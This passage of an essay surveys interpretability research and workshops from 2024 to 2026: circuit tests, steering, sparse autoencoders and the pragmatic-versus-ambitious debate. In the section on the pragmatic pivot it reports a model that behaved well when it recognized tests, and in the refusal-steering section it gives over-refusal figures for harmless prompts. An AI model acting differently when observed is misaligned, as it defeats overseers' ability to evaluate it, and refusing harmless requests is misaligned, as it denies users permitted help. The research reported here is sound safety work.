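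They also tried InversionView on the circuit in GPT-2 small that picks "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues had worked out the roles of its 26 heads using various specially designed experiments. InversionView suggested a different role for only three of them, which had also been hard to interpret with the earlier methods.

One limit is that the researcher picks both D and ε, and the team set ε so that they could read coherent concepts from the samples. LIME gave the analyst some of the same freedom in choosing how fast the weights fade, and this freedom makes it somewhat easier to find what one hopes to find. The work is also limited in scale, since the largest model they tried, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, and they studied only a few of its heads without attempting a full account. Someone also has to read the samples, which can be laborious when a model has many activations of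 interest.

### Third prize: are the circuits really circuits?

Researchers who publish a circuit claim that a small part of the network does the job. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this claim into statistical tests. They treated a model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another, and a circuit as a subset of the edges. To run the circuit alone, they replaced what the other edges carry with activations from a similar input that lacks the clue. They set three strict tests:

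- *Equivalence*: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. The team allowed the circuit to win between 40 and 60 percent of the time.
- *Independence*: without the circuit, the rest of the network's score should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: every edge should matter. The team added useless random edges to the circuit and checked whether removing a real edge changed the score more than removing one of these.

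They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from models that researchers had built by compiling a known program into weights, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern. The indirect-object circuit, in GPT-2 small, chooses between names such as Mary and John. Another circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The fourth predicts the next variable name in code documentation.

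| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Mary or John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Variable names | fail | fail | pass |

The two circuits in GPT-2 small, the only ones from a model trained on ordinary text at scale, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the Mary circuit and about half of those from the year circuit, and both still imitated the model as well as before.

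The strict tests are hard to pass, and the team also ran looser ones that compared the circuits with random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits with 90 percent as many edges as the whole model. The circuits had evidently captured something, but they included unnecessary parts and were incomplete.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of checking a circuit by removing it and measuring how much the model's performance drops. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the team replaced activations with those from another sentence, but not when they set activations to zero. The measured damage therefore depends on how activations are replaced as well as on the circuit. Joseph Miller and his co-authors made a similar criticism of faithfulness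 scores that year.

In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, so a bad circuit would pass if the test used too few examples. The team did not measure how often that happens. They also kept the original experimental setups, though they note that circuits often change when the setup does.

### The boulder and the hiker

Two papers received honorable mentions, which carried no prize money. One was *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which tests sparse autoencoders on models trained on board games. Researchers know what is on the board after every move, so they can check whether an autoencoder has found it.

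The other, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), objected to the logic of intervention. Patching relies on the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The paper applied two old philosophical puzzles about this idea to neural networks.

In one case, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so neither rock seems to be a cause. Likewise, blanking out either of the hospital network's two entries alone leaves the risk at 0.7.

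Mueller recommends also running the experiment in the other direction, by switching a component on when it is off. For a patient with neither entry and a risk of 0.2, adding either the stay or the letter raises the risk to 0.7, so the experiment finds both causes. But if the network had needed both entries, with risk = 0.2 + 0.5 × min(a, b), adding one at a time would change nothing and only removal would find them, so an analyst who doesn't know which kind of network she has needs both experiments.

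Searching over combinations would be more thorough, but it soon takes too much compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

The other puzzle concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, yet the boulder did not save his life.

| Boulder rolls | Hiker ducks | Hiker lives |
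|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no (by intervention) | no |
| no | no | yes |

An analyst who keeps only the components that change the final output will keep the ducking, because the output in the second row differs from that in the first. She will drop the boulder, because the output in the third row is the same as in the first. Her circuit will then leave out the reason the hiker ducks.

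Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open model. One feature that promotes the next item in a sequence seemed to have no earlier cause. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's output, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. He advises keeping at least some of these local causes, although this makes circuits larger and harder to read.

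The objection about chains seems more serious in practice, since he showed a case of it. He concedes that nobody had yet found an example of the other problem, rocks that hit at the same moment, in a large language model, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Backup heads are a related and well-documented problem, but an analyst can find them by disabling the heads she already knows about and looking again.

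### What the earlier critics had asked for

By the standards of 2018 to 2020, the work honored in Vienna was strong on faithfulness. Shi and colleagues, who cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, compared circuits with random ones, whereas earlier authors had often relied on how convincing a picture looked. Their compiled programs and the board-game models, like the planted codes at the 2021 debugging workshop, let researchers know the right answer before they tested a method. Patching was also an advance, because few of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues examined offered a way to check a claim by changing the inside of the network. But a comparison with an untrained model undid part of the first-prize result, and that kind of comparison was already six years old, which suggests that controls were not yet routine.

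The critics' other demand, for evidence that explanations help people, had largely dropped out. The call for papers has no topic on the people who receive explanations, and none of the prize papers reports a user study. All of the prize papers are functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, and Doshi-Velez and Kim considered that level legitimate mainly after experiments with people. A mechanistic researcher could answer that nobody was offering these results to doctors or judges. On this view, only the researcher has to understand the circuit, and she shows that she understands it by correctly predicting what an intervention will do.

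This answer is reasonable for the adding network, where the missing carry predicts the errors. It is weaker when someone has to look at examples and decide what they share. Huang and colleagues formed their hypotheses by looking through dozens of samples, and in the 2020 study by Kaur and her colleagues, data scientists trusted charts too readily. As one independent check, Huang and colleagues gave the samples from the adding network to Claude 3, a language model, which identified the main information in almost all cases.

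## Rival accounts of what interpretability is for, 2024–2025

The papers honored in Vienna explained small parts of models to other researchers, and most left open how the explanations should be used. Over the next seventeen months, the organizers of four other workshops at NeurIPS and ICML each proposed a different purpose for understanding a model: to let people change its behavior, to lead to models that people can read, to alter a decision that somebody has to make, or to show what kind of thinking the model does.

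Two of these workshops took place in Vancouver on Sunday, 15 December 2024. Neel Nanda was on both programs, for a 3 p.m. talk at one and a 4 p.m. panel at the other.

### Changing what a model does

The four o'clock panel was part of the Foundation Model Interventions workshop, or MINT. A foundation model is a large model trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In NeurIPS's *Foundation Model Interventions*, the organizers worry that such models produce toxic or biased text, and propose looking inside them for "actionable mechanisms". They had in mind recent methods that control what a model writes by changing its activations or a small part of its weights. They therefore invited papers on models' inner workings, on interventions, and on efficient fine-tuning. NeurIPS's program lists 33 posters, six with "steering" in the title.

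Steering changes a model's behavior without retraining by changing its activations while it runs. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, a researcher writes multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behavior she wants and the other does not. She records the activations at one layer with each answer in place, subtracts one set from the other, and averages the differences over the questions. She then adds this average, called a steering vector, to the model's activations whenever it runs.

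Suppose there are two questions and two activations. On the first question, the activations are (3, 1) with the wanted answer and (1, 2) with the other, a difference of (2, −1). On the second, the difference is (2, 3). The steering vector is the average of these differences, (2, 1). Adding it at double strength changes the activations on a new prompt from (1, 0) to (5, 2). The vector contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of answers, so if the wanted answers also happened to be more polite, it will make the model more polite.

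Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) examined how reliably steering works in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, one of MINT's five spotlight talks. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, toward being corrigible, which means accepting correction from people. When they asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone, it chose to do so if given two options, but without options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. Researchers had often tested steering with multiple-choice questions because these are easy to score, but people mostly use chatbots in open-ended conversation.

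A single answer can also mislead. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward shortsightedness and asked whether it would take a new car now or wait a year for a better one. It answered that it would wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But the probability of the next word being "latter", meaning the wait, was 39 percent, the same as for "immediate", and "shorter" and "short" had another 16 percent combined. Another random draw would probably have produced the shortsighted answer.

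They therefore measured how likely the model was to write whole answers that showed a behavior or its opposite. GPT-4 wrote the answers in response to 50 open-ended prompts. The table gives the average change for the quarter of the answers on which the unsteered model leaned furthest the wrong way. The figures are on a rescaled logarithmic scale, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Method and aim | Wanted answers | Opposite answers |
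|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | up 0.08 | down 0.08 |
| Contrastive addition, less hallucination | up 0.03 | down 0.04 |
| Contrastive addition, corrigibility | down 0.01 | down 0.04 |
| Contrastive addition, shortsightedness | down 0.02 | down 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention, which uses probes to find the attention heads that track truthfulness and shifts only those, is the best case for MINT's view. It worked in both directions. In the last two rows, steering made the wanted answers slightly less likely and helped only because it reduced the opposite answers more. The study covers one model, and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so they may not resemble what Llama would write. The study shows that a steering method can succeed in a demonstration and do much less in ordinary use, but not how often this happens.

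A deeper objection to judging understanding by control is that people can have either without the other. Developers fine-tune models every day, usually with no idea which weights do what, and astronomers understand eclipses that they can't prevent. In the abstract of MINT's opening talk, *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) objects to sparse autoencoders on related grounds, saying that they neglect the tools and theories of causality that mechanistic understanding needs. An autoencoder learns from activations recorded in ordinary runs, and its training doesn't reward finding directions that have predictable effects when changed. Geiger proposed learning from activations recorded after interventions. On this view, control is good evidence of understanding when a researcher predicts in detail what a change will do, but weak evidence when she tries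 many changes and keeps the one that works.

### From points lists to language models

Nanda gave his talk on the evidence for sparse autoencoders at "Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future", a workshop organized by the core team of XAI in Action and several new colleagues. The workshop's website describes a spectrum that runs from decision trees, risk scores and sparse linear models for small tables of data to methods that put readable components into a large network that remains opaque as a whole. The organizers say mechanistic interpretability grew out of the latter methods. They wanted people from both ends of the spectrum to meet, along with users of attribution methods and specialists in regulation. The call for papers (Yadav, 2024, *Interpretability in Action*) had a separate track for position papers on the state of the field.

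Their view of what understanding should provide was close to Rudin's. They thought researchers should design models whose explanations are truthful and complete from the start. Rudin and Caruana gave the first two talks. Caruana's was about the "unexpected success" of readable models on tabular data, and Rudin's was titled "The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity".

Noise reduces the advantage of a complex model over a simple one, as a calculation with the hospital's points list shows. Suppose that a full account of which patients return would take hundreds of rules, and that a short list agrees with it for 90 percent of patients. Without chance, the full account would be right about everyone, 10 points better than the list. But patients also come back because of a fall or a pharmacy's mistake, and stay away because they have moved. If such accidents reverse the outcome for 30 percent of patients,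 whatever the rules predict, the full account is right 70 percent of the time. The list is right for 70 percent of the patients on whom the two agree and 30 percent of the others, or 66 percent overall. The advantage shrinks to 4 points, and at 40 percent noise it would be 2. A complex model would also have to learn its hundreds of rules from noisy records, and might lose the remaining advantage by learning some of them wrong.

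This argument is strong for hospital records but weak for chatbots. No one has a short list of rules that writes English nearly as well as a neural network, so the choice Rudin wants to give a court doesn't exist for chatbots. The organizers' standard also counts against the modern end of their spectrum, because most circuits and features are themselves post-hoc explanations, which may be unfaithful. A points list is its own complete explanation, while a circuit may account for only one behavior on one type of sentence.

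The organizers raised this problem on their website, where they ask when people should use interpretable models, when they should use post-hoc methods, and whether there is a legal need for interpretable models. A legislature could reasonably require a readable score for parole decisions, but a law requiring readable chatbots would in effect ban chatbots. The organizers put Rudin and Caruana on a panel with David Bau and Victor Veitch, who study the insides of language models.

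### Findings that change a decision

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability met at ICML on 19 July 2025. In their call for papers, the organizers asked for uses of interpretability against problems such as hallucination and bias, model designs and training methods based on its findings, and comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting. They also invited papers that questioned whether actionability should be a goal.

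The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability accepted 82 papers as posters, 20 of them online only. One poster, *Steering off Course*, was about the unreliability of steering, and another tested steering on free-form summaries instead of multiple-choice questions. The workshop also had invited and contributed talks. One contributed talk, *Actionable Interpretability with NDIF and NNsight* (Bortz, 2025), was about tools for running experiments on the insides of large models.

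Seven months later, the organizers and several colleagues set out their full position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al.). They define work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide action toward a goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested it. The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" rates low on both. Caruana's doctor, who finds the asthma term and sets it to zero, takes a precise action, which would also rate high on testing if she showed that patients did better.

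One barrier they list is that reviewers reward new methods and may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Another is that most methods need access to a model's weights, while the powerful models that people worry about most are usually proprietary. They also report that 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to the workshop had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. The figure may be high because a single complaint was enough to count, but these papers came from people who had chosen a workshop on this subject.

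Orgad and colleagues' examples of success include a study of robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed the result, to find harmful demonstrations. They matched or beat the best previous results with 33 percent of the original training data. Anyone can check the choice of which recordings to discard by training the robot again. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are few. They also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models. They ask researchers to always compare against such baselines, much like the "fair fight" that the Vienna organizers had wanted.

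The most serious objection is that nobody knows in advance which findings will be useful. Bau argued this in a December 2025 essay defending curiosity-driven research. According to an attendee's post, *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), someone at the workshop asked the panel how to make interpretability more interesting to other fields. One panelist answered that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and the panelists then agreed that the matter was more complicated.

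Orgad and colleagues reply that actionability should be a yardstick and that not all work has to be immediately useful. However, one of their examples supports Bau. They credit induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. The 2021 article that first described these heads studied models with at most two layers and proposed no such application, so it would have rated low on both of their scales. A yardstick can also become a requirement when reviewers apply it, as the 21.8 percent suggests. Their case is stronger for work presented as useful, because it is fair to ask for evidence from an author who promises safer chatbots. The dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches in mechanistic interpretability involves some of the same points.

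Been Kim, a co-founder of WHI, had opened the day by describing interpretability as bringing knowledge from the machine to people, and controllability as bringing the machine closer to people's understanding. The attendee, who works on additive models like Caruana's, had a different complaint: he or she thought that newcomers from mechanistic interpretability mostly wanted control, while older applications depended on experts who could recognize a surprising pattern. In the last invited talk, Eric Wong described work with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, including a system that explains and labels video of gallbladder surgery. If the attendee is right, better metrics will do little for such applications unless more doctors and astronomers take part.

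The organizers have scheduled their next edition for 9 October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models (Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, 2026). Srinivas, of the Interpretable AI team, drew a different lesson from the shortage of applications. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Srinivas and co-authors call on the field to work on its foundations.

### Describing models as a psychologist would

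Yonatan Belinkov, who had long complained that mechanistic researchers neglected earlier work, made a similar case for usefulness in December 2025. In his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, he said that language models still have many problems that interpretability has not solved. He also recommended two workshops at the end of that week, the second mechanistic workshop and a new workshop.

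The new workshop, CogInterp (2025), met on 7 December in San Diego, during NeurIPS. Its organizers drew on the example of psychologists, who can describe how people do mental arithmetic without tracing neurons, by working out what people keep in memory and in what order they do the steps. The organizers proposed describing models at this level, which lies between testing what a model can do and reverse-engineering its weights. For them, understanding a model meant explaining how it does a task in terms such as memory, strategy and belief. They invited papers on behavior, the processes behind it, and how abilities develop during training.

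The program had four spotlight talks and about 85 posters. One poster listed in CogInterp's *Accepted Papers*, "Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning" by Leroy Wang, Tom McCoy and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, returned to the finding by Jacob Feldman, a speaker at the first WHI, that concepts with longer logical formulas are harder for people. For example, "a recent stay or a discharge letter" mentions two entries. People find "exactly one of the two" harder, because its formula, "a stay and no letter, or a letter and no stay", takes four mentions. The poster examined whether language models that learn a concept from examples in their prompt also favor short formulas, and its title suggests that they do. If so, researchers could predict which concepts a model will get wrong before testing it, without examining its weights.

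The text that some models write before they answer often reads like someone thinking aloud. At the workshop, Subbarao Kambhampati's group presented a poster called "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!", which warned against reading human thinking into a machine that merely produces similar results.

The hospital network computes 0.2 + 0.5 × max(a, b), which a psychologist might describe as having the concept "recently in hospital". Another network could compute 0.2 + 0.5 × (a + b − ab), which adds the two entries and subtracts their overlap. Both networks give the same risk for every possible patient, so no test on real records can show which one has the concept. A mechanistic researcher could find out by setting the product ab to zero in the second network, which would make it output an impossible risk of 1.2 for a patient with both entries.

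Cognitive scientists can't look inside the minds they study, so they address this problem by designing unusual cases on which rival accounts disagree. For example, if both entries are 0.5, a value no real record contains, the first formula gives 0.45 and the second 0.575. This works when a researcher has already thought of both accounts. The workshop also accepted studies of models' internals, so its organizers did not depend on behavior alone.

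### Turning up refusal

The four accounts lead to different judgments of the same work. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), a poster at the ICML workshop, is one example. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, a co-author, had also worked on the experiments with apartment prices. The team wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, to refuse dangerous requests more often without being retrained.

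They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. Then they gave the model one dangerous request, for a manual on making a firebomb, and found that fewer than 100 features were active while it refused. They forced candidates among these to a high value on 250 test questions, and feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently. In the main experiments, they held this feature at 10 or 12, whatever the input. For comparison, they also gave the unaltered model a system prompt, a standing instruction, telling it to consider safety before answering.

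| Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Academic questions right | Math problems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal figures are from a benchmark that includes prompts written to trick the model. The gap between the refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests is 52 percentage points for the unaltered model, 51 with the system prompt, 50 with the feature at 10 and 28 with it at 12. By this rough measure, steering made the model refuse more of everything without making it better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Steering did better than the system prompt on a second benchmark, of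 simple prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The model refused 45.6 percent of the safe prompts with the feature at 12 and 55.2 percent with the system prompt.

By MINT's standard, the team understood something real. Refusals rose steadily as they turned the feature up, even on kinds of attack they had not used to find it. They tested the model on its own freely generated text and compared it with the unaltered version, as Pres and colleagues recommend. But the intervention cut the model's math score by more than half, which is far from the fine-grained control the organizers had hoped for.

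A researcher on Rudin's side of the Interpretable AI workshop would trust the label "refusal feature" least. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature mediates a behavior if changing the feature reliably changes the behavior, but allow that the feature may also have other meanings. The damage to math is evidence that the refusal feature does, so the label is an incomplete post-hoc explanation. She might prefer a separate filter with written rules that anyone can read and dispute, though it would miss many rephrased requests and the model behind it would remain a black box.

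Orgad and colleagues use almost this case as an example of a proper test, asking whether steering with sparse autoencoders improves refusal more than a targeted prompt does. On these figures, an engineer about to release the model would probably choose the prompt, which stopped more of the multi-turn attacks and left accuracy almost unchanged. The study rates high for proposing a precise action and testing it carefully, but the action turns out to be a poor one. The result is still useful because it could keep a company from making an expensive mistake, though that is an odd kind of success for an interpretability method. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand the side effects before anyone deploys such steering.

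CogInterp might have rejected the paper. Its call for papers lists work on how models refuse unsafe queries as an example of what could be out of scope, because such work may not aim to explain a model's cognition. The drop in accuracy would interest its organizers more than the refusals. The model never refused a benchmark question, so over-caution is not an obvious explanation for its wrong answers. The academic questions have four options each, so the model's 36 percent is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A cognitive scientist would check which questions the model now gets wrong. If they are mostly about weapons, drugs or disease, the feature may represent something like danger. If they are spread evenly across subjects such as algebra and history, the setting probably disrupts the whole model, and the refusals are one effect of that disruption.

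## Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, 2025–2026

The second Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability met in San Diego on 7 December 2025, the same day as CogInterp. The keynote speakers were Chris Olah, Been Kim and Sarah Schwettmann (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). Kim had co-founded WHI nine years earlier, and Schwettmann is a co-founder of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems.

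The organizers later wrote in the abstract of ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people had attended the NeurIPS workshop. That would be about one in forty of everyone registered for NeurIPS that year. The home page doesn't list the number of submissions or any prizes. It reports that the Vienna workshop received more than 140 papers, so the 93 accepted there were at most two thirds of them.

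The day before submissions closed, the organizers reminded authors that they would reject papers that "downplay or omit significant limitations" and would welcome replications, critiques and inconclusive results (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Reminder*, 2025). Such a rule can't make authors disclose limitations they haven't noticed. The paper that won first prize in Vienna, for example, was weak because it lacked a comparison with an untrained model.

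### A team changes course

Six days before the workshop, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that this goal still feels far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful. Its new approach, which it calls pragmatic, is to pick problems that bear on whether the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) goes well, and to check progress by experiment.

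Months earlier, Nanda had already stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025. Wiblin reported that Nanda thought detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would still help, as long as other techniques filled the gaps.

The team's leading example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misalignment, or behavior that goes against what people intend. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one, it chose the most ethical action. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

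This is a mild but real case of the danger described in the first section, in which an agent notices a test and behaves well until the test ends. The 8 percent figure is rough. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of the test. Some of the bad behavior could also be a side effect of the subtraction, as when the refusal feature disturbed Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic. Subtracting random vectors of the same length is one way to check for this.

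In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave as the team announced its change, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. The team recommends "method minimalism", in which a researcher starts with the simplest tools, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the text a model writes before it answers, and designs something new only after these have failed. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from a group at Oxford, warns that the reasoning a model writes down is not a reliable guide to what happens inside it.

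The team's main advice is to work on a proxy task, which is an objective task with measurable results that tracks progress toward the real goal. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make you believe you had come closer to that goal. Suppose the hospital wants nobody to die at home because the network rated them low-risk. A suitable proxy task would be to use the network's activations to flag patients it wrongly rated low-risk, then check the flags against death records. Reconstructing the activations more accurately would be a poor one, because the hospital could succeed at it and still miss every one of those patients.

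Proxies can also mislead. Predicting readmission was a proxy for finding patients in danger, and it failed because patients who die are not readmitted. The team's criterion doesn't prevent such mistakes, because the people who chose readmission would have said that success brought them closer to their goal. A proxy task can expose a method that fails, but choosing the task still takes judgment about what it might leave out.

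### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Nanda's team criticizes its own past work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how few dictionary entries they used and how well they rebuilt the activations. Newer designs improved these numbers, but it was unclear how much a smaller error mattered if it wasn't zero. In the pentagon example, an autoencoder could exactly rebuild the activations for a pregnant patient with epilepsy while its active entries indicated hemophilia. The team now says it learned little about whether autoencoders can make any activation readable in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 article on a one-layer model.

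Testing the autoencoders on a practical task was more informative. The usual comparison is with a probe, which can outperform an autoencoder. For example, a hospital may want to detect patients in danger at home, using an autoencoder that has one entry for heart failure and another for frailty. Danger depends on both. A probe can learn to weigh them as 0.8 × heart failure + 0.6 × frailty, while an analyst who wants a single readable entry uses only heart failure.

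| Patient | In danger | Heart failure | Frailty | Probe's score | Heart failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| B | yes | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| C | no | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

AUROC is a common measure of a detector. Pair each patient in danger with each patient who is not, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient in danger gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe gets all four pairs right, for an AUROC of 1. The heart-failure entry ranks C above B, so it gets three pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. Using both entries would match the probe here, but in a real model the autoencoder also loses whatever it fails to reconstruct.

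AxBench, the benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues mentioned in the last section, made this comparison for 500 concepts on two of Google's small Gemma models. Probes detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.695 for sparse autoencoders. Steering was scored from 0 to 2, with higher scores for text that expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and autoencoders scored 0.165.

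The detection figure is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because the benchmark picked each entry by its written label, while the probes learned from labeled examples. When the team used the same examples to pick the entry, the autoencoders' score rose to about 0.92, a little below that of the probes. Much of the gap therefore came from labels that described their entries poorly, which is a serious fault in a method valued mainly because people can read it.

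Researchers had a better reason to expect autoencoders to outperform probes in unfamiliar conditions. A probe can learn anything that correlates with the right answer in its training data. If most of the dangerous requests there are short, it may learn to flag short requests. An autoencoder entry that means "request for a weapon" should keep working when the requests get longer. In early 2025, Nanda's team tested this by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in ordinary requests, then evaluating them on prompts written to trick the model. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the trick prompts. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder entries did worse, and training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

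Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, looked for other conditions that might favor autoencoders. On 113 labeled datasets, they made the task harder by using few examples, very unequal groups, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoders did best on some datasets. But adding them to a collection of standard methods, and choosing the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, brought no consistent improvement.

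All these tests suit probes, because in each the researcher already knows what she is looking for and has examples of it. She can't train a probe for something she hasn't thought of. Nanda's team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering the unexpected, which is closer than detection to what Caruana wanted from readable models. However, *Automated interp Research Agenda* notes that not all of the entries are interpretable or actionable, and suggests either rethinking whether they are the right units or asking models questions in plain language.

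### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal opinion. He defines the ambitious aim as fully understanding how neural networks work, and he thinks reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated".

His first argument, made with debugging in mind, is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. Two programs can produce the same output for different reasons, and a programmer who sees only the output has to guess which program produced it. The test-aware agent from the first section raises the same difficulty.

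The pragmatic team can answer that Anthropic faced this problem with Sonnet 4.5 and made progress with one steering vector. That is a fair reply, but Lindsey's team already suspected test awareness, so it knew which vector to compute. Nobody can build a vector for a hidden aim that nobody suspects, and Adebayo and his colleagues had met the same difficulty with planted signals. A complete account of the model would list the aim even if nobody had suspected it. This seems to me the best argument for the ambitious side, though it requires a nearly complete account, which nobody has for any large model.

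Gao also points to progress, including his own team's work on circuit sparsity. The team trained language models while forcing nearly all their weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

One resulting circuit decides how to close a quotation in computer code, where a string that opens with a single mark must end with one. It works in two steps:

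1. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string should end, an attention head looks for the place where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

A person can follow all of this, unlike the workings of the 26 heads that choose between "Mary" and "John". The team also checked that this part of the network could do the task on its own and that the network failed without it. Circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

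A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability, so no company would build its main product this way. Gao's team hopes to use sparse models as a guide to ordinary ones, but so far the clearest results are for small models doing simple tasks. This is again Rudin's choice between a readable model and a black box, except that here the black box needs far less computation.

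A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that no person could fully understand a capable model, because it captures more of the world's detail than one person can hold in mind. The commenter anticipated that Gao could fall back on a weaker aim, in which someone with enough time could answer any particular question about the model.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one critic doubted that plans built on expected impact lead to great discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Darwin predicting the uses of the theory of evolution before he had developed it. The critic also complained that whole areas of safety research no longer aim to solve misalignment. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could reduce the risks a good deal. A third asked whether curiosity deserved so much credit, given that it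 had helped bring about dangerous AI.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind's team doesn't say that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and it allows curiosity-driven projects that have a time limit and end with a proxy task to confirm the findings. The two sides disagree mostly about how long to wait for results. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken" but grants that a slow bet on understanding is hard to argue for when people expect powerful AI soon. Someone who expects it within a few years has reason to use the tools at hand, while a method that would take fifteen years to mature is worth starting now if powerful AI is decades away. Neither side's experiments settle when it will arrive.

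### Training a model to explain another

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which accompanied a Transluce paper on a new method called Predictive Concept Decoders, takes a third position. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in actual behavior but says both sides are missing something.

Such a system has two parts. An encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts. A decoder receives only that list and a question in English about the model's behavior, which it must answer. Training rewards correct answers. For the hospital network, the list might be "recently in hospital, over 75", and the question "Would the risk fall if the discharge letter were missing?" Rerunning the network without the letter shows whether the answer was right. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not its entries help anyone make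 predictions.

This builds the goal of a proxy task into training and doesn't require anyone to trace circuits. It shares a risk with the explainers described at the 2023 healthcare workshop, because an encoder rewarded only for the decoder's answers could produce a list that works for the decoder but misleads a human reader. Testing whether people can answer the same questions from the list would help detect this.

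### A dead salmon

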